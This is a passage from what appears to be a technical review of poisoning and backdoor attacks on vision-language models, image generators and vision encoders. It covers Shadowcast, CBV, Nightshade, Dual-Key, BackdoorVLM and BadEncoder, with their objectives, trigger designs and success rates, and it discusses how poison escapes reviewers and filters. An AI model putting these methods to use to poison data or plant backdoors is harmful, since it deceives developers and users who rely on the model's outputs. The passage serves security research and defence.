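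$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here $F$ is an image encoder and $\epsilon$ is the most that any colour value may change. Xu and colleagues set it to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 200 can end up between 192 and 208. A person will hardly notice a change of that size. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and if each one shifts slightly in the direction that helps the attacker, the encoder's output vector can move a long way.

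The attacker publishes the altered photograph with its caption. A reviewer sees a low fuel light and a sentence about refuelling. During fine-tuning, the language model receives only the encoder's output, which resembles that of a check engine light, so it learns to respond to such output with text about fuel. Later, a driver photographs a real check engine light and asks what it means, and the model answers that the car needs refuelling.

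The driver's photograph is unaltered and contains no trigger. The attack also affects every picture of a check engine light, so it is broader than targeted poisoning of a single photograph. The common practice of freezing the encoder during instruction tuning helps the attack, because training then can't move the two lights' vectors apart again.

### Mislabelling and persuasion

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus varying numbers of poisoned examples, then tested it on 200 new pictures of each affected concept. In addition to the dashboard-light attack, they tried to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. With 30 poisoned examples, both attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%, the success rate was over 95% for the Trump-Biden attack and over 80% for the dashboard-light attack. Scores on two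 standard tests of visual question answering barely changed.

Their other type of attack, which they call a persuasion attack, aims to make the model describe a picture misleadingly rather than name it wrongly, such as by presenting junk food as healthy or video games as good for children's physical health. GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer conveyed the false idea, and people who checked 270 answers per task agreed with it 99% of the time. The video game results need some caution because a model trained only on clean data already described gaming as physically healthy for about half the pictures.

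The answers also vary in how persuasive they are likely to be. One poisoned model defended video games by mentioning hand-eye coordination and reflexes, which a parent might believe. Another, shown a hamburger and chips, praised the tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce in the picture, and a person looking at the same meal would probably think the model had misread the photograph. In a survey of 11 people, participants rated the poisoned models' answers as coherent, though relevance fell slightly on the junk food task. They had been told not to mark answers down for being factually wrong about the target concept, so the survey measured fluency more than how well the answers could deceive people.

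The survey also covered only the models' answers. Nobody asked people to pick out poisoned photographs from a mixed set, so the claim that human inspection can't detect them rests on example pictures.

An attacker may not know which encoder the developer will use. To test whether the attacks would still work, Xu and colleagues computed the alterations with two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's. The attacks became weaker but mostly still worked. Adding more poison generally made them stronger, but it did not reliably do so for the junk food attack with MiniGPT-v2.

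When Xu and colleagues applied JPEG compression to every training picture, the attack remained effective in three of the four tasks, even though JPEG discards fine detail and might be expected to remove such faint changes. In most cases, the attack worked better still when the attacker allowed for compression while computing the changes. Randomly resizing and cropping the pictures during training did not stop the attack either. A developer therefore can't rely on routine image processing to clean the data, although it may weaken some attacks.

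### Why another test found no effect

The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* also tested Shadowcast, using it to try to make two models call a car a banana. The attack's success rate was 0% on both. Guo and colleagues, who developed the clean-label attack CBV, ran Shadowcast too and got a result between 0% and the earlier one.

| Test | Concepts swapped | Poisoning rate | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
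| Xu and colleagues | Trump to Biden | about 1.4% | over 95% |
| Xu and colleagues | Check engine light to low fuel light | about 1.4% | over 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | People to dogs, in captions | 5% | 56% to 58% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Car to banana | about 1% | 0% |

The amount of poison doesn't explain the zero result. The benchmark added 200 poisoned pictures to about 20,000 clean examples. That is four times as many poisoned pictures as Xu and colleagues needed, though they made up a slightly smaller share of the data. The benchmark also allowed the same maximum change to each colour value.

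*BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to the choice of concepts, since Shadowcast was designed for swaps within a similar category. This is plausible because two politicians in suits look similar in photographs, as do two orange dashboard symbols, so the encoder's vectors for them probably start close together. A car and a banana look very different, and small pixel changes may not be enough to move a banana's vector to a car's.

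The result for people and dogs suggests that distance isn't the only factor, because that swap also crosses categories and worked more than half the time. However, Guo and colleagues used more poison and set the perturbation to 0.1 for the attacks they compared. If that is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, it allows about three times as much change as the original attack did.

Clean data may matter as well. The benchmark kept correctly described pictures of cars in the training set to stop the model from confusing cars and bananas when no trigger was present. This makes sense for a backdoor, but Shadowcast has no trigger and is meant to cause that confusion, so the clean pictures worked against it. A test that tried to make the model confuse cars with lorries, with the same clean data, would help to separate the two explanations. Until someone runs one, the 0% result is good evidence that Shadowcast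 doesn't work on every pair of concepts, but weak evidence that a developer is safe from swaps between similar things, which users are least likely to notice.

### Keeping the original caption

Shadowcast counts as clean-label poison under the definition used here because its pictures match their captions. Guo and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the attacker takes an existing pair and may change only the picture. Shadowcast doesn't meet it because it rewrites the caption to stress the target concept. An attack that meets the stricter definition is harder to carry out, but it could fool even a reviewer who has the original captions to compare.

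CBV meets this stricter condition. It plants a backdoor that makes a model label people as dogs when a picture contains a trigger, a faint pattern computed once and added to any picture. The attacker takes a correctly captioned picture, such as one of a dog, and alters it so that its vector resembles that of a picture of a person with the trigger. To do this, CBV adds noise to the dog picture and has a diffusion model remove it, rather than changing pixels directly. At each step, CBV steers the result towards the vectors of the triggered picture and its description. The diffusion model thus redraws part of the dog in a way that looks natural but has the features the attacker wants.

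CBV changes only the regions that matter most to an image classifier, to keep the background clean. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including Shadowcast, leave visible specks in plain areas such as sky or walls. Their comparison pictures support this, but if their attacks did allow three times as much change as Shadowcast's own paper, Shadowcast would look worse in their pictures than in that paper. They also support their claim that CBV looks natural mainly with example pictures and automatic similarity scores, rather than by having reviewers try to find the poison.

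CBV succeeded about 60% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% and nearly 80% at 4%, but the model's performance on ordinary pictures falls as the poisoning rate rises. Guo and colleagues chose 5% as a compromise. At that rate, CBV succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on captions across four vision-language models. Earlier clean-label attacks, mostly designed for image classifiers, reached 15% at best. Attacks that are allowed to change the captions still did somewhat better than CBV, at 88% to 95% excluding Shadowcast.

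The compromise lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures from 78.2% to 74.9%, and its score for agreement with human captions from 131 to 121. Guo and colleagues describe this as almost no loss, which seems generous, though several of the attacks with altered captions did similar damage. A developer who knew how well the model should perform might notice the drop, but would have no particular reason to suspect poisoning.

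The attacker doesn't need the victim's model, since CBV computes everything with a public copy of CLIP. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which should help the attack, but it worked about equally well on the other three models. In Guo and colleagues' tests, CBV took about 29 seconds per picture, compared with 205 for Shadowcast on the same equipment.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

CBV alters the pictures both in training and when the attacker uses the backdoor. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the pictures unaltered and uses an ordinary object as the trigger. If the object is a dog, any photograph with a clearly visible dog activates the backdoor.

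To build the training data, the attacker uses a small classifier to score how strongly each picture shows the chosen concept. Pictures that score above a threshold get a poisoned response, and the rest keep their normal ones. The attacker sets the threshold to produce the desired poisoning rate. In captioning tests on three datasets, the attack made LLaVA insert the attacker's phrase 96% to 100% of the time. It was less successful at low poisoning rates. For one concept on BLIP-2, the success rate was about 17% when 1% of the data was poisoned and 60% when 2% was.

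The pictures contain no sign of the poisoning, so a reviewer who examined only them would not detect it. But anyone reading the responses in the captioning tests would notice the inserted phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection". An attacker could choose something less obvious, such as a favourable remark about a brand whenever a car appears, but Shen and colleagues did not show that readers would miss such a phrase.

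This is also a training-level attack, because it gives the poisoned examples extra weight in the loss, and a person who runs the training has little need to fool a reviewer. The concept trigger's main advantage comes when the model is in use. Shen and colleagues tested a defence that passes each picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and redraws it. This disabled the pixel-based triggers, but the concept trigger kept working because the redrawn picture still showed a dog. The disadvantage for the attacker is that dogs are common, so ordinary testing could set off the backdoor by accident.

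A second attack in the same paper uses no poisoned examples of its target. To make a model misname cats, Shen and colleagues first removed every example whose text mentioned a cat. They then added a temporary layer that represents the model's output in terms of recognisable concepts, and trained the model to suppress the concepts most closely linked to the word "cat". They discarded the layer after training. The resulting LLaVA model failed to name cats 99% of the time when trained on COCO, 71% on Flickr30k and 34% on Flickr8k, usually naming another animal, such as a dog, instead. Caption quality on COCO also fell noticeably. A reviewer who checked every training pair perfectly would still miss this attack, because the fault comes from the training objective.

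### Nightshade and image generators

An attacker can poison text-to-image generators on the same principle, but with the roles of the concepts reversed. Shadowcast attaches the text about fuel lights to the vector of an engine light. To make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs, the attacker must attach the word "dog" to the features of a cat. The poison is a real photograph of a dog, with a caption about a dog, altered so that the generator's image encoder gives it the features of a cat.

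Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed this attack in *Nightshade* to challenge the belief that poisoning a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures would take millions of poisoned ones. They argue that the size of the dataset matters less than the number of training pictures for a given concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions, and even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%.

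Captions vary enormously and most words are rare, so even a large dataset has relatively few pictures for most concepts. The paper's abstract puts the typical number per concept in the thousands, but 0.04% of 600 million is 240,000. The abstract's figure fits the 1 million pairs on which Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, which included an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept they attacked.

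Nightshade first tested openly mismatched pairs, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. When the model trained from scratch was given 500 of these pairs, human raters judged 82% of its generated pictures wrong, and with 1,000 pairs the figure rose to 98%. The Nightshade attack needs fewer pairs because its poison is more consistent. Its captions focus on the attacked concept, and its target features come from typical generated pictures of cats. The poisoned pairs all pull the model in the same direction, while clean photographs of dogs pull it in slightly different directions because they vary in pose, setting and style.

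With 50 Nightshade pictures, attacks succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 the rate was above 84% on all four generators tested. An attack counted as successful if the output no longer looked like the requested concept, so garbled pictures count as well as clean swaps of a cat for a dog. With 25 poisoned pictures, people considered only 40% of the nominally correct outputs usable, and some had flaws such as a dog with six legs.

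Three of the four generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, had already finished their main training. Shan and colleagues added the poison while updating them on 100,000 new pairs. If pictures related to each attacked concept were about as common in that update as in the original data, the update contained only around 160 clean ones per concept, so 100 poisoned pictures would have made up more than a third of the total for that concept.

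They also found that when a model trained from scratch, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. In the text-model experiments, a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples was enough, but the clean data added was mostly unrelated to the poison. A photograph of a dog, by contrast, directly contradicts poison about dogs. This may also help explain why the correctly described cars in *BackdoorVLM* were such an obstacle for Shadowcast.

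The original training data for the finished generators contained an average of about 986,000 pictures related to each attacked concept. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning one concept from the start of training would take nearly 20,000 poisoned pictures. Nobody has tested this, but the estimate suggests that the figure of fewer than 100 applies to later updates and small models.

The poison also spreads to related prompts, probably because the generator works from vectors of the prompt and related words have similar vectors. Shan and colleagues report that attacking "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons and imitations of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, so a user can't avoid the damage by choosing a related word. When 250 attacks on different concepts were combined, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures, even for prompts that nobody had targeted.

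### Poison as protection for artists

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a tool for people whose work is used for training without permission. Artists can put their sites on opt-out lists or ask crawlers to stay away, but they can't enforce these requests or check whether companies obey them. If enough pictures treated with Nightshade were online, a company that ignored the requests would risk damaging its model, which might make paying for licensed pictures the cheaper choice. The group's earlier tool, Glaze, is meant only to stop someone from copying one artist's style from a handful of their pictures, whereas Nightshade is meant to damage the general model for everyone.

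That last feature raises an ethical objection. The damage reaches users who had no part in collecting the model's data, and a small group building an open model may be less able to repair the damage than a large company. The method also works equally well for someone who has no artwork to protect and wants to sabotage a concept in the model.

The deterrent also has practical problems. One artist's portfolio probably doesn't contain enough pictures of one concept, so the effect depends on many people taking part. If they steer the same word towards different targets, the poison may lose some of the consistency that makes it potent. A company that notices the damage after an update can return to the previous version of its model. Protection applied today also has to withstand every filter developed later, because the artist can't recall copies that a company has already downloaded.

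*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) describes a way to detect pictures altered by Nightshade and similar tools and then remove the alterations. The method learns the typical patterns from examples, and anyone can make more examples by running the public tool on clean pictures. A new version of Nightshade could use different patterns, but pictures already online would keep the old ones. It is therefore risky for an artist to treat Nightshade as lasting protection, though it still has some value as a deterrent because cleaning costs money and a company has to know that it needs to do it.

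### Which checks the poison may fail

A reviewer checking pairs one at a time would probably accept most of the poisoned pairs from Shadowcast, CBV and Nightshade, although no experiment described here has measured how often reviewers catch them. Reviewers would do better if they could compare each picture with the original, especially for CBV, which allows large changes as long as the result looks natural. Its pictures scored 0.71 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original. A checksum would also reveal that a known picture had changed. Neither comparison is possible if the attacker took a new photograph and published only the altered version.

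An automatic check of whether each picture matches its caption has a better chance of catching poisoned pairs if it uses the same encoder as the model in training. For Shadowcast to work, that encoder must give the picture of a fuel light a vector close to that of an engine light, so the caption about fuel should fit slightly less well. But the two lights are so similar that this difference could be lost among the many unpoisoned pairs with imprecise captions. Nightshade may be harder to catch this way, because it targets the generator's image features, and a filter based on CLIP measures different ones.

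Testing the finished model is more promising against attacks that have no trigger. A tester who thinks of the right concept will see the fault, for example by showing a model poisoned by Shadowcast a few photographs of check engine lights, or by asking a generator poisoned by Nightshade for a dog. CBV uses a trigger, so the same tester could try thousands of ordinary photographs of people and never see a dog in the answers.

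## Does the image or the text carry a backdoor more strongly?

An ordinary user is less likely to set off a backdoor by accident if the trigger has two parts, one in the image and one in the text. Suppose one question in a thousand contains the trigger word, and one picture in a thousand contains something that looks like the trigger patch. If the two are unrelated, only one input in a million contains both. A tester who tries the word or the patch alone should also see nothing unusual. But the attacker must control both inputs to use the backdoor, so a sticker on a lamp post isn't enough if somebody else types the question.

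All of this assumes the model learns to require both parts. In most experiments, it learned to respond to the text alone unless the training data prevented this.

### Dual-Key backdoors

In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) tested two-part triggers on the models then used to answer questions about pictures. These models received each picture only as the output of an object detector, a separate frozen network that picked out 36 regions and described each as a set of numbers. This is a training-level attack, although the method changes only the data.

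Walmer and colleagues used a two-part trigger, a small square patch in the middle of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question, which was meant to make the model answer "wallet". They poisoned 1% of the data, in three equal groups. One group had both parts of the trigger and the answer "wallet". The other two had only the patch or only the word, and kept their correct answers. These counter-examples train the model to ignore either part alone.

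Patches of a single colour worked poorly. With a magenta patch, the attack succeeded 78% of the time when the patch and the word were both present, but also 23% of the time with the word alone. Walmer and colleagues suspected that the detector often distorted or missed the patch, so they designed patches that it would reliably identify as a particular object. The best of these, which the detector labelled as purple flowers, succeeded 98.3% of the time with the word and the patch together, 1.1% with the word alone and almost never with the patch alone. Even with a tenth as much poisoned data, the rates were 91.1% with both and 1.3% with the word alone.

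They then trained models on the same patch without the counter-examples. The attack now succeeded 99.99% of the time with both parts present, but it also succeeded 98.2% of the time with the word alone. The models had learned an ordinary text backdoor. A researcher who measured only the success rate with both parts present would have thought this version slightly better than the one that needed both.

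Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use counter-examples for the same reason. A trigger with $n$ parts has $2^n-2$ incomplete combinations, so a two-part trigger needs two kinds of counter-example and a four-part one needs 14. Each extra part therefore increases the amount of data the attack must add. By default, the attack adds fully triggered examples equal in number to a tenth of the original dataset, and the same number of each kind of counter-example.

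### Five aims and twelve attacks

*BackdoorVLM*, the November 2025 benchmark, compares image, text and two-part triggers on newer models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It covers five things an attacker might want:

- a fixed refusal message in place of an answer
- a fixed phrase added to the end of a normal answer
- compliance with a harmful request
- a swap of one concept for another, in this case calling a car a banana
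- a description of a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa.

Three of the twelve attacks use text triggers: an invented word, a set of four odd words, and a whole sentence. Five work through the image: a small patch of noise, a cartoon blended faintly over the whole picture, a wave pattern, one specific picture that serves as the trigger, and Shadowcast's altered photographs. The other four have two-part triggers: a simple combination of the invented word and the noise patch, an adaptation of Dual-Key, a simplified version of the attack by Liang and colleagues, and VL-Trojan. Some attacks suit only some of the aims, so the comparison has gaps.

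In the main tests, the researchers trained the connector and the language model for two passes on data with about 1% poison, and kept the vision encoder frozen. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 1.5 percentage points on both models. They measured this drop against the models before any fine-tuning, so the clean data may have caused some or all of it.

When the backdoor was meant to force a refusal, text triggers succeeded 99.9% to 100% of the time. Among image triggers, the noise patch succeeded 0% of the time on LLaVA and 5.2% on Qwen, while the blended cartoon succeeded 97.3% and 64.3% of the time. An image trigger can therefore be nearly as strong as a text trigger, at least on LLaVA, but the choice of trigger matters far more for images than for text.

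*BackdoorVLM* attributes the difference to area, since a change to the whole picture is easier to detect than a small patch. That can't be the full explanation, because the wave pattern also covers the whole picture and produced a refusal only 14% of the time on Qwen. The patch's 0% is also hard to reconcile with *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, where a patch worked every time on LLaVA at the same poisoning rate. One possible reason is that *BackdoorVLM* put its patch at a random position in each picture, which needed more poison to work in Carlini and Terzis's tests.

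### When the text part is enough

The benchmark's researchers also tested each half of the two-part triggers separately. In the main tests, they had trained the models on examples with both parts and no counter-examples. The text part alone triggered the forced refusal 99.8% to 100% of the time on both models, and the image part alone never did. The image part mattered almost as little for the added phrase and for harmful requests.

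The concept swap came out differently. The table shows how often each half made the model call a car a banana.

| Model | Two-part trigger | Text part alone | Image part alone | Both parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word and noise patch | 74.2% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Dual-Key | 22.6% | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 66.2% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Liang and colleagues, simplified | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
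| Qwen2.5-VL | Word and noise patch | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Dual-Key | 14.5% | 11.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 51.4% | 3.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Liang and colleagues, simplified | 37.8% | 3.6% | 50.1% |

The text part is still the stronger half in every row, but adding the image part raises the success rate by 2 to 15 points. *BackdoorVLM* takes this as a sign that the models learned some connection between the two modalities. For Dual-Key, the patch itself may instead explain the gain. The researchers computed the patch so that CLIP, the source of LLaVA's encoder, would give it a vector close to that of the phrase "a photo of a banana". The model may therefore represent the patch as somewhat like a banana, in which case the patch would have some effect without any poisoning.

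### More poison for the image

The noise patch failed at a 1% poisoning rate because that was too little poison for it. At about 5%, it produced the refusal on LLaVA 99% of the time. Its success rate was at least 98% for the added phrase and for harmful requests, 72% for the concept swap and 65% for the Mona Lisa. The wave pattern improved too, reaching 99% for refusals. More training also helped, as the patch's success rate at 1% poisoning rose quickly over the first few passes through the data.

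The researchers then varied which parts of LLaVA they trained, again with the noise patch and 5% poison. These are the results when they trained all the weights in those parts.

| Parts trained | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
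| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

The first row surprised me most because the language model's weights never changed, yet it produced the attacker's refusal sentence word for word in almost every case. The encoder had learned to turn any picture with the patch into vectors that lead an unaltered language model to write that sentence. Training the encoder also worked much better than training the language model for making the model see the Mona Lisa, but much worse for swapping cars with bananas. The swap requires changing one object while keeping the rest of the scene, which is probably harder to do by altering the vectors alone.

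### Preference for language or missing counter-examples

Two things could explain why text dominates two-part triggers. The models may favour language in general. Or the training data may have lacked examples in which the text part appeared alone and triggered nothing, in which case responding to the word alone would have fitted the data as well as responding to the word and the patch together.

An experiment in the benchmark's supplement tests whether the models can learn not to respond to the text part of the trigger alone. For every example with both parts, the researchers added one with only the text and one with only the image, each paired with its normal response. If the models can't learn this, the text alone should still activate the backdoor. The table gives the results for the forced refusal.

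| Model | Two-part trigger | Text alone, before | Text alone, after | Both parts, before | Both parts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word and noise patch | 100.0% | 79.1% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 100.0% | 9.3% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Liang and colleagues, simplified | 100.0% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word and noise patch | 99.8% | 9.8% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
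| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 100.0% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Liang and colleagues, simplified | 100.0% | 7.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

In four of the six rows, the text part alone went from working nearly always to working less than 10% of the time, while the full trigger kept most of its strength. So for these triggers, the missing counter-examples were the main reason the text alone had worked. The VL-Trojan rows show that both models could detect the patch all along but didn't use it because the word was enough.

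*BackdoorVLM* draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. It reports that text still dominates, since the text part alone succeeds more often than the image part alone. That is mostly true, but the text part alone should be compared with the complete trigger, because a model that has learned to require both parts should respond to neither one alone. For harmful requests, VL-Trojan on LLaVA scored 0.1% with text, 0% with the image and 99.3% with both, which I wouldn't call dominance by text.

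The exception for the word and noise patch on LLaVA makes sense, because at this amount of poison LLaVA had failed to learn the patch even as a trigger on its own. If the model can't detect the patch, an example with both parts looks the same as one with only the word, so the training data pair the same input with opposite responses. Consistent with this, the rates for the word alone and for both parts stayed within about 4 points of each other for all five aims. The third LLaVA row is harder to explain, because for harmful requests the same trigger rarely worked with the text alone (3.1%) but nearly always worked with both parts (97.6%).

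With counter-examples, the attacker had to supply about 600 altered examples instead of 200, because the benchmark's 1% counts only examples with the full trigger. The full trigger also became weaker in most cases. On the concept swap, VL-Trojan fell from 55.9% to 33.8% on Qwen, but by only 6 points on LLaVA. A defender who searches for text triggers may find a two-part backdoor trained without counter-examples, but would probably miss one trained with them.

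### Why the word wins by default

A model can rely on only one half of the trigger because the training data lacks counter-examples. This lack doesn't explain why the model nearly always relies on the text half, since the rule "respond to the patch" would have fitted the data just as well.

A simplified model of training suggests an answer. Let the word add $w_T x_T$ to the score for the attacker's response and let the patch add $w_I x_I$. The $x$ values measure how clearly each part reaches the model, and training sets the weights $w$. If every poisoned example contains both parts, and the model currently gives the attacker's response a probability of $p$, each training step changes the weights by

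$$\Delta w_T \propto (1-p)\,x_T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta w_I \propto (1-p)\,x_I$$

Starting from zero, the two contributions grow in the ratio $x_T^2 : x_I^2$. If the patch's signal is a fifth as strong as the word's, the word ends up with 25/26 of the total, or about 96%. By then $p$ is close to 1, so both weights almost stop changing and the patch's contribution stays small. A counter-example that contains only the word still produces a large error, which lowers the word's weight and makes the model depend on the patch again.

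In this account, text carries the backdoor more strongly because a word is a clearer signal than an image patch, and the model need not favor language in general. Walmer and colleagues gave the same reason for their results. A trigger word is always the same token, whereas a patch goes through an encoder or detector that nobody trained to recognize it.

Research on unpoisoned models supports a similar view. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that vision-language models tend to believe the text when it contradicts the picture, which it calls "blind faith in text", and suggested that the language model's text-heavy training might be responsible. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate the strength of the evidence from the model's bias. They gave four open models pictures and passages that supported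 different answers, and blurred the pictures or scrambled the passages by varying amounts. Their formula for the model's preference is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

where $s$ is positive if the model prefers the text's answer, $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage and the picture each shift the model's answer when shown alone, and $\pi_0$ is its preference with neither. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ capture the bias. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences on new combinations of blur and scrambling.

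With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence, partly because the passage states its answer while the picture needs interpreting. Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, gave more weight to the picture, but Qwen3.5 still followed the text on one set of questions because the text evidence was so much stronger. A smaller version of the benchmark's Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards text, giving it up to 1.45 times the weight of the picture. Barua and colleagues did not study backdoors, so this is only a parallel, but it shows that a model following the text is weak evidence that it is biased towards text.

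### Image editors and robots

A test on an image editor suggests that text can weaken the effect of an image trigger even when the model is explicitly trained to respond to that trigger. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to make it produce a picture of a cat when triggered. When they trained with an image trigger alone, it worked 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for a text trigger alone.

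Wang and colleagues then trained with both parts of the trigger. In one version, every poisoned example contained both the image part and the text part. In the other, equal groups of poisoned examples contained the image part alone, the text part alone or both, and all three groups had the cat as their target. To measure each part's contribution, they averaged its effect on its own and its added effect when the other part was already present. On a scale where complete success is roughly 1, the text part scored between 0.74 and 1.00 across all their settings, and the image part scored between 0.004 and 0.14.

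In the second version, the training data included many examples in which the image part alone should produce the cat, so a lack of examples can't explain why the image trigger was weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that text produces stronger and more consistent gradients and that image features fit less well into the space the two modalities share, but they tested neither idea. Their clean data may also have contributed by training the model to reproduce the input picture unchanged, which could encourage it to copy a patch along with the rest of the picture.

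The evidence on robots conflicts. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in them and reports average success rates of 66.7% for a text trigger, 46.2% for a visual one and 58.4% for both together. *FlowHijack* (2026) calls these models "vision-dominant" and predicts that a text trigger would probably have little effect. It bases this on two small tests of an unpoisoned model, which continued its task when the researchers added related words to the instruction or left out a noun. I give more weight to *AttackVLA* because it trained models on the triggers and measured the effect. A model that ignores a missing noun may still learn to respond to a strange word if every training example containing that word has the same outcome.

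## Does a poisoned encoder pass its behaviour to models built on it?

In *BackdoorVLM*, training only the vision encoder was enough to make an unchanged language model write the attacker's refusal. A tampered encoder could therefore carry a backdoor into other developers' models, unless their own training removes it.

Developers often leave a downloaded encoder unchanged because training one from scratch is expensive and further training can make a good one worse. Liu and Zhang (2025) note in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* that LLaVA's CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4's encoder, from the EVA family, both stay frozen throughout training. The vectors a frozen encoder produces for a triggered picture go straight to the next component.

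### One picture, three components

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the connector and $p$ for the language model's probabilities. A vision-language model then gets from a picture $I$ and a question $x$ to an answer $y$ in three steps:

$$v = E(I), \qquad z = P(v), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid z, x)$$

Suppose an attacker alters the encoder into $E'$ so that, for any picture with the trigger $\Delta$,

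$$E'(I\oplus\Delta) \approx E(I_{\text{target}})$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the trigger and the target is the Mona Lisa. A user submits a photograph of a bus with the trigger in it and asks what it shows. The connector receives nearly the same vectors as it would for the painting, and the language model describes a painting of a smiling woman. Most of the information about the bus was lost before it reached either of them.

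The model processes the user's question separately from the image, so its answers to follow-up questions are also about the painting. This attack is more flexible than TrojVLM, which inserts text the attacker chose before training.

Training a new connector on clean pictures probably wouldn't stop the attack. The altered encoder gives the triggered bus the Mona Lisa's usual vectors. If it still gives the real Mona Lisa those vectors too, a connector that learns to translate them will treat the bus as the Mona Lisa.

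### BadEncoder and image classifiers

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) introduced this type of attack for image classifiers. The attacker either trains the encoder or downloads a clean one, alters it and republishes it. A customer then trains a classifier on the encoder's vectors, using clean labelled pictures that the attacker has never seen.

The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled pictures and at least one picture of the class that the classifier should wrongly report, such as a truck. With $f$ as the original encoder, $f'$ as the altered one, $r$ as the truck picture, $e$ as the trigger and $s$ as cosine similarity, the attacker minimises

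$$-\operatorname*{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x\oplus e), f'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r), f(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_x\, s\big(f'(x), f(x)\big)$$

The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the truck's vector where it was, so a later classifier still recognises it as a truck. The $\lambda_2$ term does the same for ordinary pictures, which preserves the classifier's accuracy. The remaining term moves the vectors of triggered pictures towards the truck's.

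With the full objective, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on a classifier of everyday objects. Without the $\lambda_1$ term, success fell to 59%. Without the $\lambda_2$ term, it fell to 9%, because the encoder became so poor that the classifier misread the truck picture itself.

The attack's success rate ranged from 95% to 99.7% across small encoders and classifiers for objects, traffic signs and house numbers. Accuracy on clean pictures usually changed by less than one percentage point. A single encoder could also contain backdoors for three tasks, with success rates of 93% to 100%.

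Jia and colleagues then altered OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. They had no access to its 400 million training pairs, so they used 50,000 small pictures from the standard CIFAR10 dataset. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, both on classifiers newly trained on the encoder and in zero-shot use. However, the zero-shot result on house numbers means little, because the clean model was right only 12% of the time and already gave the attacker's digit for 54% of triggered pictures.

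BadEncoder thus fooled both kinds of classifier, whereas Carlini and Terzis's backdoor did not always carry over to a linear classifier.

The attack depends on the customer's classifier recognising the attacker's reference picture, which the attacker can't test in advance. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks from the internet. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier misclassified them. Using all three together gave a rate of 99.2%, so an attacker can reduce the risk of failure by collecting several pictures.

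The trigger, a white square, was also large. It covered about 10% of each small picture and 5% of each picture given to CLIP, compared with 0.5% for Carlini and Terzis's standard patch. The attack works only on customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

### BadVision and pictures that are not there

A vision-language model needs more detail from its encoder than a classifier does. Liu and Zhang note that classification typically uses about 512 numbers, while an encoder may pass more than 40,000 to a language model. To make the language model describe a particular picture, the attacker has to control most of the numbers it receives.

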